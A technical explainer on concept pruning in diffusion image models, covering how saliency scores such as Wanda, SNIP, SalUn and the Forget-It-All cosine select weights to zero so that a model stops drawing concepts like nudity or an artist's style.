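# Concept-sensitive and concept-agnostic neurons in generative models: selecting and pruning weights to remove a concept

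## Neurons, weights and pruning in image-generating models

Text-to-image models are neural networks that produce a picture from a written description. They can draw most things that appeared often in their training images, including things their owners don't want them to draw, such as naked people or work in the style of a living artist. Concept pruning is one way to remove such an ability from a trained model. Researchers look for the small set of internal connections that respond to the unwanted concept and set them to zero, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

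Researchers call the connections they cut "concept-sensitive neurons" because these respond reliably more to prompts that contain the concept than to matched prompts without it. "Concept-agnostic neurons" respond to many different concepts. Researchers think these support image generation in general and try not to cut them. Most of the evidence comes from two methods. *ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2025) mainly targets one concept at a time, while *Forget-It-All* (Deng, Hui and colleagues, 2026) targets many at once.

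### From noise to image

Both methods operate on diffusion models. To train one, engineers take a real image, mix random noise into it, and have the network estimate the noise. If $x_0$ is the clean image and $\epsilon$ the noise, the mixture at noise level $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $a_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so that at high $t$ almost nothing of the image remains. Training pushes down the squared difference between the true noise and the estimate. A network that estimates noise well can also help to subtract it, and if it starts from pure noise with no picture underneath and repeats the subtraction enough times, a picture comes out.

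In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) greatly reduced the computation that diffusion requires by running it on compressed images instead of pixels. In their text-to-image model, an encoder compresses a 256 × 256 color image into a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers per cell, which is 48 times less data. All the noising and denoising happens on that grid, and a decoder turns the final grid back into pixels in a single pass. Stable Diffusion, the openly released model used in nearly all the pruning experiments, has this design.

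A text encoder called CLIP splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into vectors. The main network receives a grid of random noise, the current step number and these vectors, and estimates the noise in the grid. A fixed rule, called the sampler, subtracts part of that estimate, and the slightly cleaner grid becomes the input for the next step. Rombach and colleagues trained with 1,000 noise levels, but generation can skip most of them. Chavhan and colleagues and Deng and colleagues both use 50 steps, which is a common choice, but the model does not require that number. *Faster Diffusion* (2023) uses 50 steps with a sampler called DDIM and 20 with the faster DPM-Solver. The weights are the same at every step, from the first, when the grid is pure noise, to the last, when only fine detail is missing.

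A small change in a prompt's wording can change only part of the image. *Diffusion Explainer* (Lee, Hoover and colleagues, 2023), an interactive visualization for non-experts, compares two prompts for a picture of a bunny, one of which adds a phrase with the word "pixar". The added phrase makes the bunny more cartoonish but doesn't change its pose. Pruning methods rely on pairs like this, a concept prompt and a base prompt that lacks the concept, to separate the concept from the rest of the scene.

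### Inside the U-Net

The network that estimates the noise is a U-Net, named for the way it shrinks the grid in stages and then enlarges it again. The U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 has 860 million parameters, according to *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026). Some of its layers are convolutions, which combine each cell of the grid with its neighbors. Between them are transformer blocks, which contain the layers relevant here.

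Self-attention lets each location in the picture draw on every other location. Cross-attention brings in the prompt. It computes queries $Q$ from the image grid, and keys $K$ and values $V$ from the text vectors, and combines them as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

Cross-attention compares the query at each image location with the key of every text token and gives that location a mixture of the tokens' values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. Many earlier methods of concept removal edit the cross-attention layers, a natural choice because the text enters the model there.

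The feed-forward block handles each location by itself, and it is where the pruning methods mostly cut. It consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them:

$$h = \sigma(W_1 z), \qquad z' = W_2 h.$$

Here $z$ is the vector that describes one location. $W_1$ maps it to a vector $h$ of hidden values, the function $\sigma$ (GEGLU) lets some signals through and damps others, and the layer $W_2$, called FFN-2, maps the result back to the original size. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 such blocks.

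These models are now old. According to Shirvani, many leading systems have moved to transformer backbones and to training schemes known as flow matching and rectified flow, which need fewer sampling steps. Transformers also contain feed-forward blocks, so concept pruning could be applied to the newer designs too. Both groups also report results on SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, but it still uses a U-Net, with 2.6 billion parameters, and most of the published numbers come from the earlier 860-million-parameter U-Net.

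### Neurons and weights

A neuron is a unit of a layer, with all its incoming or outgoing connections. A weight is a single connection between two units. If $h$ has twelve entries and $z'$ has three, then $W_2$ has three rows and twelve columns, or 36 weights, and each entry of $h$ is the output of one hidden neuron. Setting the fifth column of $W_2$ to zero removes three weights and switches off the fifth hidden neuron. Setting only the entry in row two, column five to zero removes one weight, so the fifth neuron still feeds the first and third outputs but no longer feeds the second.

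The literature blurs the distinction between neurons and weights. Chavhan and colleagues do separate "weight neurons", the entries of a weight matrix, from the neurons at a layer's output, but their central term, "skilled neuron", means a single entry $W_2[i,j]$. Deng and colleagues likewise write "neuron $(i,j)$" for one connection. When they report pruning fewer than 0.3 percent of neurons, they are counting weights, and most of the units those weights belong to stay in use. So a "golf ball neuron" in these papers is usually a single connection rather than a unit that activates for golf balls. It is one of many thousands, scattered over the network, that together carry more signal when the prompt mentions a golf ball.

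### Pruning, and pruning in reverse

Pruning started as a way to make networks smaller. Large networks contain many weights that hardly affect the output, and setting those to zero can save memory and computation with little loss of quality. The procedure needs a score for each weight and a cut-off. Wanda, a method for language models on which *ConceptPrune* builds, zeroes the lowest-scoring k percent of weights in each row of a matrix. A mask, which is a table of zeros and ones with the same shape as the matrix, records the selection. The sparsity is the fraction of weights selected. It is hard to interpret without knowing which weights were counted in the total, because one percent of a single matrix is a far smaller share of the whole model.

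Concept pruning reverses the ranking and removes the weights that matter most to one concept. To find them, the methods use matched prompts and look for weights that matter more with Van Gogh in the prompt than without. Removing the weights that matter most for a cat in the style of Van Gogh would wreck the model, because they include the ones that matter for any cat, and probably the ones that matter for any picture.

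Pruning should remove the concept while preserving everything else the model can generate. Either aim is trivial alone, since setting every weight to zero removes any concept and leaving the model unchanged preserves the rest. Cutting more weights makes it more likely that the model can no longer generate the concept, but also more likely that some of the cut weights were needed for other outputs.

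Model owners have legal and ethical reasons to remove a concept. Their models are trained on up to billions of images scraped from the web, often with little human checking, and can imitate living artists or produce explicit pictures. Owners could clean the data and train again, but that takes a lot of computation. Rombach and colleagues designed their models to need less of it, yet training an ImageNet model much smaller than their text-to-image one still took the equivalent of 271 days on one V100 graphics processor. Deng and colleagues report that removing one concept takes 11 seconds in one part of their paper and about 1.4 minutes of processor time in another, and both figures are far less than retraining would take. Filters on prompts or finished images also need little computation, but they protect only a service that the owner runs, because anyone who downloads an open model can delete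 the filter. Chavhan and colleagues argue that zeroed weights are safer in this respect, because the change is part of the model itself.

### Measuring what went and what stayed

For objects, most tests use Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection with classes such as church, golf ball and tench (a fish). Researchers prompt the edited model for a class and pass the images to ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Forgetting accuracy is the share of images prompted for a removed class in which the classifier still recognizes that class, so lower is better, despite the name. Preserving accuracy is the same share for the classes meant to stay, so higher is better. Even the unedited model scores below 100 percent. Deng and colleagues measured an average of 90.3 percent for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and only 67.6 percent for cassette players.

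They also fold the two numbers into one. With $P$ for preserving accuracy and $F$ for forgetting accuracy, both as fractions, their overall score is the harmonic mean

$$\frac{2P(1-F)}{P+(1-F)}.$$

The harmonic mean is low when a method does badly at either forgetting or preserving. A model that outputs only noise has $P = 0$ and scores zero, and an untouched model with $P$ and $F$ both at 0.9 scores 0.18. Deng and colleagues don't highlight the best preserving accuracy by itself, because a method can achieve it by failing to forget anything.

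The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt by comparing the vectors that CLIP assigns to each. Researchers usually compute it on captions from COCO, a set of everyday photographs, where Stable Diffusion 1.5 scores about 31. Across the nine removal methods that Deng and colleagues compare on the ten-class task, CLIP scores range only from 27.9 to 31.6, while forgetting accuracy ranges from 1.9 to 78.2 percent, so a loss of two CLIP points is large. For artistic styles, researchers also use the score to measure removal, and a low score on a prompt that names the painter counts as success.

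Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far the statistics of a large batch of generated images are from those of real images. A lower FID indicates that the batch as a whole is more realistic, but the images may still not match their prompts.

Researchers test for explicit content by running the NudeNet detector on images generated from I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. The two main papers count different things. Chavhan and colleagues count prompts that yield nudity, which fell from 796 to 47 after pruning. Deng and colleagues count exposed body regions, including armpits and feet, detected with confidence above 0.6, and their total fell from 743 to 32. The similarity of the starting figures is a coincidence, and comparing 47 with 32 does not show which method works better.

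### GAN Dissection

Before Stable Diffusion existed, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tried removing objects from generated images by switching off parts of the generator. Their paper, *GAN Dissection*, studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a random vector into an image in one pass and are trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The generators took no prompt, and each produced one kind of scene, such as churches, bedrooms or conference rooms. A "unit" in this work is one channel of a layer's output, a small map of values across the picture, so it corresponds to a whole neuron.

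Bau and colleagues first matched units to objects. A segmentation network marked which pixels of each generated image belonged to a tree, a sofa or a window, and they measured how much each unit's active region overlapped with those pixels. Because overlap does not show that a unit causes an object to appear, they then set units to zero or to a high value and measured how much of the object vanished or appeared. They used an optimization procedure to search for the units with the largest combined effect on an object, and kept the top 20 of the 512 in the layer.

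In conference rooms, switching off 20 units removed most of the people, the curtains or the windows, depending on which units were chosen. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms, but in bedrooms they were as hard to remove as chairs were in conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that this reflects how optional each object is in the scenes the generator has learned to produce. A conference room more or less has to contain chairs, and a bedroom has to have a window.

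That is a hypothesis, and their own figures allow a simpler one, that removing 20 units may leave enough others to draw the object. In a dining-room generator, 31 of 512 units matched tables or parts of tables, and in a living-room generator, 65 matched sofas. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, the follow-up by Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), is consistent with this explanation. One unit in a kitchen generator predicted large windows with 78.2 percent accuracy, but the generator often drew large windows while that unit was inactive. In church scenes, removing the 20 most tree-specific units reduced the area of trees by only 53.3 percent over 10,000 images. The side effects were mild. Buildings stayed the same, and the generator filled in the wall and windows behind the missing trees.

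One of the 2018 experiments, which did not involve removing objects, may be the best evidence that cutting units can be harmless. The team picked out by hand 20 units that tended to produce visual glitches and switched them off. On images where those units were highly active, FID improved from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units instead, 4 percent of the layer, left FID almost unchanged at 43.17.

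The 2020 paper also contains an early case of pruning in reverse, removing the most important units instead of the least, in a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Bau and colleagues removed the 20 units (again of 512) that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4 to 53.5 percent, where guessing gives 50, while accuracy over all 365 classes only fell from 53.3 to 52.6 percent. Keeping those 20 units and removing the other 492 left ski-resort accuracy at 77.7 percent but severely reduced accuracy on nearly all other classes. Concept pruning needs a clean division between units that serve the concept and units that serve others, but the four most important units here detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, which also occur in other scenes. It was their combination that was specific to ski resorts. Across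 the network, the units that best matched a human concept were the ones that mattered to many classes. Superposition, in which one unit or weight carries several unrelated concepts, would make the division even less clean.

Bau and colleagues could switch units off and look at the result because a layer had 512 of them and each acted once per image. A U-Net has 860 million weights, and each acts at all 50 steps, perhaps strongly at some and hardly at all at others. Nobody can test them one by one, so concept pruning in diffusion models depends on a score that estimates how much each weight contributes, based on a modest number of generated images.

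## Scoring how much each weight contributes

The direct way to find out what a weight does is to set it to zero, run the model again and compare the results. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, write the effect of removing weight $w_j$ as

$$\Delta L_j = L(w) - L(w \text{ with } w_j = 0),$$

where $L$ is the loss, a number that is high when the network does its task badly. A network with $m$ weights needs $m+1$ runs over the data, one with everything in place and one for each missing weight. For the 860 million weights of Stable Diffusion's U-Net, generating a single image per missing weight at one image per second would take about 27 years. Saliency scores replace this experiment with a calculation that takes seconds or minutes, and each of them leaves something out.

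### Weight magnitude

The score that takes the least compute is the absolute value of the weight, $|W_{ij}|$, which requires no data and no run of the model. The reasoning is that a connection multiplies its input by the weight, so a weight near zero passes on almost nothing.

That holds only if the inputs are of similar size. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Wanda, gives the example of a unit with two inputs, $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Suppose $w_1$ is 0.1 and $x_1$ is 100, while $w_2$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 2. The first connection contributes 10 to the output and the second contributes 2, yet magnitude pruning removes the first. This matters in large language models, where a few hidden features are about 100 times larger than the rest. When Sun and colleagues zeroed the smallest half of the weights in LLaMA-7B,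 a seven-billion-parameter language model, its average accuracy over seven tasks fell from 60.0 to 46.9 percent.

A more basic problem for concept removal is that a weight's magnitude doesn't depend on the prompt. Ranking weights by magnitude gives the same order for golf balls as for churches, so magnitude alone can't identify the weights that matter for either. Magnitudes are also hard to compare across layers because, as Lee and colleagues point out, normalization layers (which rescale the signals inside a network) affect the scale of the weights in different ways. Most of the better scores still use magnitude as one factor.

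### Gradient scores

The gradient $\partial L/\partial w_j$ is the rate at which the loss $L$ changes with the weight $w_j$. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train networks, computes it for all the weights at once.

SNIP turns this into an estimate of removal. Lee and colleagues attach a switch $c_j$ to every weight, so that the network uses $c_jw_j$, with $c_j = 1$ for a connection that is present and $c_j = 0$ for one that is gone. Instead of flipping the switches one at a time, they calculate how the loss responds when a switch moves down very slightly from 1:

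$$s_j = \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_j}\right| = \left|w_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}\right|.$$

The second form, which *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) writes out, follows from the chain rule. Lee and colleagues also divide each score by the sum of all the scores, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Computing the scores takes only one forward and one backward pass over a batch of examples. Lee and colleagues used batches of 100 or 128 for their small image classifiers.

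The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly as the weight goes from its current value to zero, but the real loss may curve. For example, if the loss is $(w-1)^2$ and $w=1$, the gradient is zero, so the score is zero, but removing the weight raises the loss from 0 to 1. Older pruning methods used the curvature instead, with the score $w_j^2H_{jj}/2$, where $H_{jj}$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to $w_j$. In this example, that score is exactly 1. However, the full matrix of second derivatives has $m^2$ entries for $m$ weights, which is too many for large networks, and keeping only the diagonal ignores how weights interact.

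Training a diffusion model pushes the average gradient of the denoising loss toward zero. A weight the model depends on heavily may therefore have a small gradient because training has already found a good value for it. The gradient won't vanish completely on images of one concept, but a low score is still weak evidence that a weight is unimportant.

SNIP also discards the sign, for a reason that doesn't carry over to concept removal. Lee and colleagues designed it for networks that have not yet been trained, and they want to keep any connection with a large effect on the loss, in either direction, so that training can adjust it. They object that earlier scores that keep the sign require a trained network. Stable Diffusion is already trained, and someone who zeroes its weights without retraining needs to know which way each removal pushes the output.

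Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, use a simpler gradient score. They compute the denoising loss on images of the concept that they want the model to forget, and mark a weight if

$$\left|\frac{\partial \ell_f}{\partial w_j}\right| \ge \gamma.$$

SalUn sets the threshold $\gamma$ at the median, so the mask covers half the weights. Its score uses the gradient alone, while SNIP multiplies the gradient by the weight. SNIP's product estimates the effect of shrinking a weight by a given fraction, whereas the plain gradient gives the effect of moving it by a given amount. For example, SalUn scores a weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 5 ten times higher than a weight of 1 with a gradient of 0.5. By a linear estimate, however, zeroing the first weight changes the loss by 0.05, and zeroing the second changes it by 0.5. SalUn's score is reasonable for its own use, since SalUn retrains the marked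 weights instead of zeroing them, but it is a poor guide to pruning.

Fan and colleagues tested whether the mask matters by comparing it with a random one on a small diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They had the model forget airplanes. With the random mask, some of the images prompted for airplanes were pure noise, and images of several other classes deteriorated. Neither problem occurred with the gradient mask, so the gradients carry some information about which weights to change. However, the evidence for this comparison is sample pictures, and a mask that covers half the network does little to locate a concept.

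Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, object that SalUn's loss has no real connection to the concept. A denoising loss on pictures of naked people depends on everything in those pictures, including the furniture. Their method, TRuST, generates an image $I_c$ for the concept prompt $c$, measures how well the two match, and takes the gradient of that:

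$$\left|\frac{\partial\,\text{CLIPScore}(I_c, c)}{\partial w_j}\right| > \mu + 2\sigma.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the gradient sizes. This threshold is much stricter than SalUn's median, because at most a fifth of any set of numbers can be that far above the mean. Mansi and colleagues apply it to the query, key and value weights of cross-attention, and their "concept neuron" is again a single weight. The calculation needs a finished image, and the gradient must pass back from CLIP through that image into the U-Net.

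They report that the noise-based score needed more than five times as many training steps and eight times as much time to remove a concept, even when they recomputed SalUn's mask after every step. SalUn also trains toward a different objective, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the score. The CLIP score still has some of the problem it is meant to solve. An image matches "a naked person" partly because it shows a person, so weights that help the model draw people also receive large gradients. Like SalUn's score, the CLIP score ignores the size of the weight and the sign of the gradient.

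In both SalUn and TRuST, the set of marked weights changed after each training step. This observation applies to every score in this family, because a gradient depends on the model's current weights. Once many of them have changed, the old scores no longer describe the model.

### Keeping the sign: Cones

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Cones*, use SNIP's product but keep the sign. Their aim is the opposite of removal. Given a few photographs of one particular cat, say, they want Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate that cat in new settings. Their loss $L_{con}$ is low when the model reproduces the cat from a special identifier in the prompt and can still draw other cats. A weight counts as a "concept neuron" if

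$$\theta\,\frac{\partial L_{con}}{\partial \theta} > 0,$$

which means that shrinking the weight a little lowers the loss. Zeroing these weights makes the subject appear, without any training. In the model's attention maps, which show where in the picture each word of the prompt acts, the outline of the subject emerges at its identifier as soon as the weights are off.

The term "concept neuron" has nearly opposite meanings in two papers on the same family of models. In *Cones* it refers to weights that suppress the subject, and in TRuST to weights that strongly influence the concept in either direction. Pruning the *Cones* weights would therefore add the subject to the model rather than remove it.

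Liu and colleagues also try to reduce the error of the straight-line estimate. The simplest version of their method evaluates the product at $K$ values between the present weight and zero, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. In the version they develop further, each step depends on the gradient at the previous step, and weights with an ambiguous sign tend to drop out. This takes $K$ gradient calculations instead of one, though they have a shortcut that speeds it up. It doesn't help with the example of $(w-1)^2$, because a weight whose gradient starts at zero never moves. They search only the key and value weights of the attention layers, following earlier work that found those layers dominate the generation of a subject.

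### Weight times input: Wanda

Wanda needs no gradients. Its score for the connection from input $j$ to output $i$ is

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\|X_j\|_2.$$

$X_j$ is the list of values that input $j$ takes over all the data, and $\|X_j\|_2$ is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared values. In the two-input example, the scores are 10 and 2, so Wanda keeps the correct connection.

Wanda's score $S_{ij}$ is exactly how far the layer's output moves when the weight $W_{ij}$ is set to zero and every other weight stays fixed. An output is the sum $Y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}X_j$, so removing the weight subtracts $W_{ij}X_j$, whose length is $S_{ij}$. The score doesn't measure whether later layers amplify or suppress that change, whereas a gradient of the final loss does take those layers into account.

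Nor does the exactness extend to removing many weights together. Sun and colleagues show this by deriving Wanda from SparseGPT, an earlier method that scores a weight by

$$\frac{W_{ij}^2}{\left[(X^TX + \lambda I)^{-1}\right]_{jj}}.$$

The matrix $X^TX$ measures how strongly each pair of inputs varies together, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Setting $\lambda$ to zero and keeping only the diagonal of $X^TX$ leaves $(|W_{ij}|\cdot\|X_j\|_2)^2$, the square of Wanda's score. Wanda therefore ignores correlations between inputs. If two connections carry the same signal with opposite signs and cancel out, Wanda will give both a high score even though removing the pair changes nothing.

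Wanda avoids the matrix inverse that SparseGPT needs. Its computation grows with the square of the layer's width instead of the cube, and Sun and colleagues find that computing the scores can be 300 times faster than with SparseGPT. They estimate the input lengths from 128 text sequences in a single forward pass. After Wanda removed half of LLaMA-7B's weights, the model's accuracy was 54.2 percent, compared with 54.9 for SparseGPT and 46.9 for magnitude pruning. LLaMA-2-70B, which is ten times larger, scored 67.0 percent with half its weights and 67.1 with all of them.

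These results show that weights with low scores are safe to remove. Concept pruning removes the weights with the highest scores, and the results don't establish that those weights carry a concept. The original motivation for the score may not apply to diffusion models either, because Sun and colleagues describe the very large hidden features behind it as unique to large language models. The score is appealing for diffusion models mainly because $\|X_j\|$ changes with the prompt, while weight magnitude doesn't.

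Chavhan and colleagues apply the formula to FFN-2, computing separate scores at each denoising step. The inputs are the hidden values $h$, and $X_j$ lists the values of hidden neuron $j$ at every image location for every prompt in the set. The score uses only the length of this list, so a neuron with the value 2 at one location and 0 at three others gets the same score as one with the value 1 at all four. One would expect the first pattern from a small object and the second from a style that covers the canvas.

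Their "skilled neurons" are single weights, but Wanda detects a response to the concept only for the whole neuron. When the prompt changes, $\|X_j\|$ changes but $|W_{ij}|$ doesn't. If adding "Van Gogh" to the prompt raises a hidden neuron's activity by 20 percent, the scores of all its outgoing weights rise by the same 20 percent, though those weights can still differ in rank.

### The cosine in Forget-It-All

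Deng and colleagues multiply Wanda's score by a measure of how closely the input resembles the output. This is the cosine of the angle between $X_j$ and $Y_i$, without its sign:

$$U_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\|X_j\|\cdot\frac{|\langle X_j, Y_i\rangle|}{\|X_j\|\,\|Y_i\| + \varepsilon}.$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The cosine is 1 if the input rises and falls in proportion to the output, and 0 if the two are unrelated (orthogonal). Deng and colleagues intend the cosine to penalize connections that carry strong signals but don't contribute constructively to the output.

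The formula is simpler than it looks. Without $\varepsilon$, the length of the input cancels:

$$U_{ij} = \frac{|W_{ij}|\cdot|\langle X_j, Y_i\rangle|}{\|Y_i\|}.$$

Now remove the absolute values and add up the terms for all the inputs of one output. Since $Y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}X_j$,

$$\sum_j \frac{W_{ij}\langle X_j, Y_i\rangle}{\|Y_i\|} = \frac{\langle Y_i, Y_i\rangle}{\|Y_i\|} = \|Y_i\|.$$

Each signed term is therefore one input's share of the output's length. The connection increases that length if its share is positive and reduces it if its share is negative. Taking absolute values removes this distinction.

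For example, suppose an image has two locations, and two inputs, $X_1 = (2, 0)$ and $X_2 = (0, 2)$, have weights 1 and 0.5. Their contributions are $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so the output is $(2, 1)$, with length 2.24. Wanda's scores are 2 and 1. The Forget-It-All scores are $4/2.24 = 1.79$ and $1/2.24 = 0.45$, which add up to the output's length. Both methods rank the weights in the same order, but the gap is wider with Forget-It-All because the second input points in a direction that makes up less of the output.

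A third input, $X_3 = (2, 1)$, with a weight of −0.4, contributes $(-0.8, -0.4)$. This points in the opposite direction to the other two contributions, so adding it shrinks the output to $(1.2, 0.6)$, with length 1.34.

| Input | Weight | Contribution | Wanda | Forget-It-All | Signed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | (2, 0) | 2.00 | 1.79 | +1.79 |
| (0, 2) | 0.5 | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.45 | +0.45 |
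| (2, 1) | −0.4 | (−0.8, −0.4) | 0.89 | 0.89 | −0.89 |

Wanda ranks the third weight last. Forget-It-All ranks it second because it is perfectly aligned with the output, though in the opposite direction. Zeroing it would lengthen the output from 1.34 to 2.24. If this output helped draw a golf ball, pruning the weight would strengthen the signal for golf balls.

The cosine can also give a score of zero to a weight that affects the output. Suppose three weights contribute $(2, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, which add up to $(2, 0)$. The second and third contributions are orthogonal to the output, so Forget-It-All scores them zero, while Wanda scores each of them 1. Zero is the right score if both weights are pruned or both are kept, because their contributions cancel. But pruning only one of them moves the output by 1, as Wanda's score indicates. Deng and colleagues describe such signals as noise,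 which isn't quite accurate, because the network may rely on one to cancel the other.

Deng and colleagues present their score as a way to approximate gradient-based pruning without backpropagation, and the simplified formula makes the relation exact. The derivative of $\|Y_i\|$ with respect to $W_{ij}$ is $\langle X_j, Y_i\rangle/\|Y_i\|$, so

$$U_{ij} = \left|W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial\|Y_i\|}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|.$$

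This is SNIP's score, with the length of one output in place of the loss. It needs no backward pass because the derivative involves only the layer's own inputs and outputs. But making an output longer doesn't necessarily make a golf ball more likely, since some outputs may suppress golf balls. Even the signed share would only indicate whether a weight supports its own output.

The score has one clear advantage over Wanda: $Y_i$ differs between outputs, so two weights that leave the same hidden neuron can respond differently to a change of prompt. It is unclear whether this or the penalty on orthogonal signals improves concept removal. The paper's ablation study varies the layer, the way of ranking weights and the number of shared weights that the method spares, but it doesn't replace the score with plain Wanda. Forget-It-All removes concepts better than *ConceptPrune* in the paper's tests,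 but the two methods also select weights differently.

The score needs few images. Deng and colleagues specify 50 samples per prompt type when defining the method, but used 10 in their experiments. Average forgetting accuracy on the ten Imagenette classes was 2.7 percent with a single sample, compared with 1.9 percent with 10 or 20. They take this as evidence that the estimate is stable, but it could also mean that the result doesn't depend much on the exact ranking.

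### Estimating the effect of ablation

Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, return to the original experiment, ablation, which means removing parts of the network and observing what changes. They assume that a measure $J$ of how strongly the model expresses a concept is roughly the sum of coefficients $\alpha_i$, one for each weight that is present. In principle, one can learn the coefficients by repeatedly removing random sets of weights, recording $J$ each time, and fitting a linear regression. When Shah and colleagues did this in earlier work, examining a single prediction took 100,000 runs for image classifiers and 200,000 for language models. In a diffusion model, each run would also involve many denoising steps.

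So the scores in the paper don't come from measured ablations. Nguyen and colleagues estimate the coefficients with the same straight-line approximation as SNIP, but keep the sign:

$$\alpha_i \approx w_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}.$$

For removal, $J$ is the squared difference between the model's noise predictions for the concept prompt and for a base condition, such as an empty prompt. A weight with a positive score makes the two predictions differ, so zeroing it should bring them closer together. The gradient treats the base prediction as fixed, although zeroing a weight would change that prediction too.

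They checked the estimate against real ablations by removing 1,000 small random sets of weights from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one set at a time, and comparing the actual change in $J$ with the predicted one. The two correlated well. Most of the other scores have received less validation than this. But random sets consist mostly of ordinary weights, while the method removes the most extreme ones all at once, so a linear estimate could be accurate for the random sets and still be wrong for the weights the method removes.

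Another of their experiments suggests that the linear model fails for large changes. They enlarged the negative weights instead of zeroing the positive ones, and this should also weaken the concept. If the effect were linear, multiplying the weights by 1.5 would have half the effect of multiplying them by 2. Average accuracy on the target classes was 78.3 percent with a factor of 1.5, within 0.1 points of the unedited model, and 3.5 percent with a factor of 2. Some of that drop may come from the classifier, which can keep recognizing a chain saw as the images gradually get worse and then suddenly stop. Still, the drop is hard to reconcile with a model in which effects add up.

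Zeroing the top-scoring 0.1 percent of the weights in each feed-forward layer still worked well. Average accuracy on the removed class fell to 1.8 percent, while accuracy on the other nine fell from 78.2 to 71.2 percent. When Nguyen and colleagues ran *ConceptPrune* on the same model, accuracy averaged 13.3 percent on the removed class and 66.0 percent on the others. This is some evidence that a signed gradient selects better weights than Wanda does, but the comparison has problems because they ran *ConceptPrune* with a sparsity of 2 percent instead of 0.1 and had to choose one of its settings themselves, since the original paper doesn't give it.

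The gradient score was also faster, taking 66 seconds for an object compared with 230 for *ConceptPrune*, which has to generate several images to collect its activations. It used about twice as much memory (8.2 gigabytes compared with 4.0), as expected, since backpropagation stores intermediate results.

Keeping the sign of each score let Nguyen and colleagues find weights that suppress a concept. They set $J$ to the negative of the denoising loss on five real photographs of the class, then zeroed the weights with the most negative scores. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of images showing a recognizable cassette player when prompted for one rose from 7.2 to 27.6 percent. Chain saws rose from 69.0 to 98.2 percent and churches from 76.2 to 93.8, while accuracy on the other classes fell by 0.4 to 4 points. Zeroing the weights that suppress "naked" raised the number of exposed body regions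 on the I2P prompts from 798 to 991. The effect was less consistent in Stable Diffusion 2.1, where parachutes rose from 63.2 to 96.4 percent but cassette players rose only from 15.6 to 18.6, and the number of exposed body regions rose only from 761 to 786.

Nguyen and colleagues say they were the first to show that such weights exist. However, if $J$ is the negative of a loss, a negative score is equivalent to $w\,\partial L/\partial w > 0$, which is the condition that defines a concept neuron in *Cones*. The loss in *Cones* has an extra term that protects related subjects, and it is used to add a new subject instead of strengthening an old one. But in both cases, zeroing weights makes the model draw something it previously drew poorly or not at all.

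Weights that suppress a concept are a problem for any pruning method that ranks by absolute value. SNIP's score would place a strong suppressor of nudity next to a strong promoter, and zeroing the suppressor would partly undo the effect of zeroing the promoter. Wanda and Forget-It-All don't measure a weight's effect on the concept, so they can't separate the two either. The problem must be limited in practice, since Forget-It-All still removes concepts well. Either its top-ranked weights include few strong suppressors, or the promoters it removes outweigh them.

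### Important for the concept, or important for everything

Even a score that measured exactly how much each weight contributes to a prompt could rank the wrong weight first when the goal is to remove Van Gogh's style. Suppose one weight scores 2.0 on "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" and another scores 0.5. On "a cat", the first still scores 2.0, but the second scores only 0.1. The first weight ranks higher on the Van Gogh prompt because it matters for any cat, while the second matters mostly for Van Gogh's style.

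Chavhan and colleagues note that, in their own method, the top-scoring weights on the target prompts are responsible for both the target concept and the reference concept. The target prompts lack the information needed to separate the two, so more images or a better formula wouldn't help. The base condition in Nguyen and colleagues' score supplies part of that information, but an empty prompt is a coarse comparison. The difference between "English springer" and no text includes everything that makes an animal a dog, so weights used for all dogs can score as high as weights specific to springers. Telling them apart also requires scores from a closely matched base prompt.

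## Selecting the weights that respond to the concept

Without a base prompt, selecting weights by saliency score picks many of the same ones whatever the prompt is about. In *Continual Personalization for Diffusion Models*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this in Stable Diffusion 1.5 by scoring the key and value weights of the cross-attention layers with Wanda's formula and marking the high-scoring ones for each prompt. About 53 percent of the marked weights were the same for every prompt. These weights take text vectors as input, so the figure may differ for FFN-2, but it suggests that a high score often has little to do with the concept.

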